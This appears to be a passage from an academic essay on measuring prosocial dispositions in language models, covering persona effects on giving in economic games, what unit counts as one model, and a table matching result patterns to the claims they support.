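If model A gave $10 more than model B whether both played misers, saints or the Assistant, part of the disposition would belong to the network, not just to the character it plays. In Han and colleagues' games, the models' ranking changed with the persona. Their figures imply that Qwen3 ranked last of the five models when told that it was cooperative and second when told that it was selfish. This fits the view that the disposition belongs to the character, but possible confusion over the word "cooperative" makes it a poor test.

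The Assistant may also have no general disposition of its own. The models in Abels and colleagues' study may be an example, since their choices gave weight to a partner's money in choice tests but hardly any in games. If the same character made both sets of choices, any disposition it has depends on context.

A defender of the character view could reply that the games had brought out a different character. That would make the view impossible to test unless researchers had another way to tell which character was active. Anthropic's measure of how far a model's internal activity has drifted from the Assistant might provide one. Researchers would need to decide how much drift counts as leaving the character, and only then look at how much the model gave.

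### What counts as one model

In a variance table, "model" can mean a network, a dated version, a product name, or a version with a particular system prompt and reasoning setting. The choice affects what counts as error. Changes between updates count as error when the unit is a product name, but as differences between units when it is a dated version.

The unit of analysis should match the claim. For a company choosing an agent, the unit is the exact combination of model version, system prompt and settings it plans to use. A claim that one developer trains more cooperative models than another is about developers, so testing 20 versions from two developers gives a sample of only two.

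A measure that helps compare models may not predict changes within one model. Kocielnik and colleagues found that Big Five self-reports predicted essentially nothing about how a given model's behaviour changed between conditions, but differences between models' average self-reports partly predicted differences in their average behaviour. An SVO score could likewise help a buyer choose between two models without predicting when either will become less generous.

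The table shows what each pattern of results would allow a researcher to claim.

| Pattern | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The answer repeats only for one exact prompt | This version answers this prompt in this way |
| The level holds across wordings and option orders in one setting | This model gives about this much in this setting |
| Levels change between settings, but the models keep their order | This model gives more than that one across these settings |
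| The order changes between settings, and the same pattern returns with new wordings | The models have context-dependent profiles |
| The order changes, and the pattern doesn't return | The differences are probably prompt artefacts |
| The order holds in varied tests and games, and scores predict behaviour in new ones | The models differ in a general prosocial disposition |

Even the last claim needs tests in which the generous answer takes different forms. Otherwise, a habit of writing larger numbers or choosing the second option could produce the same ranking in every test.
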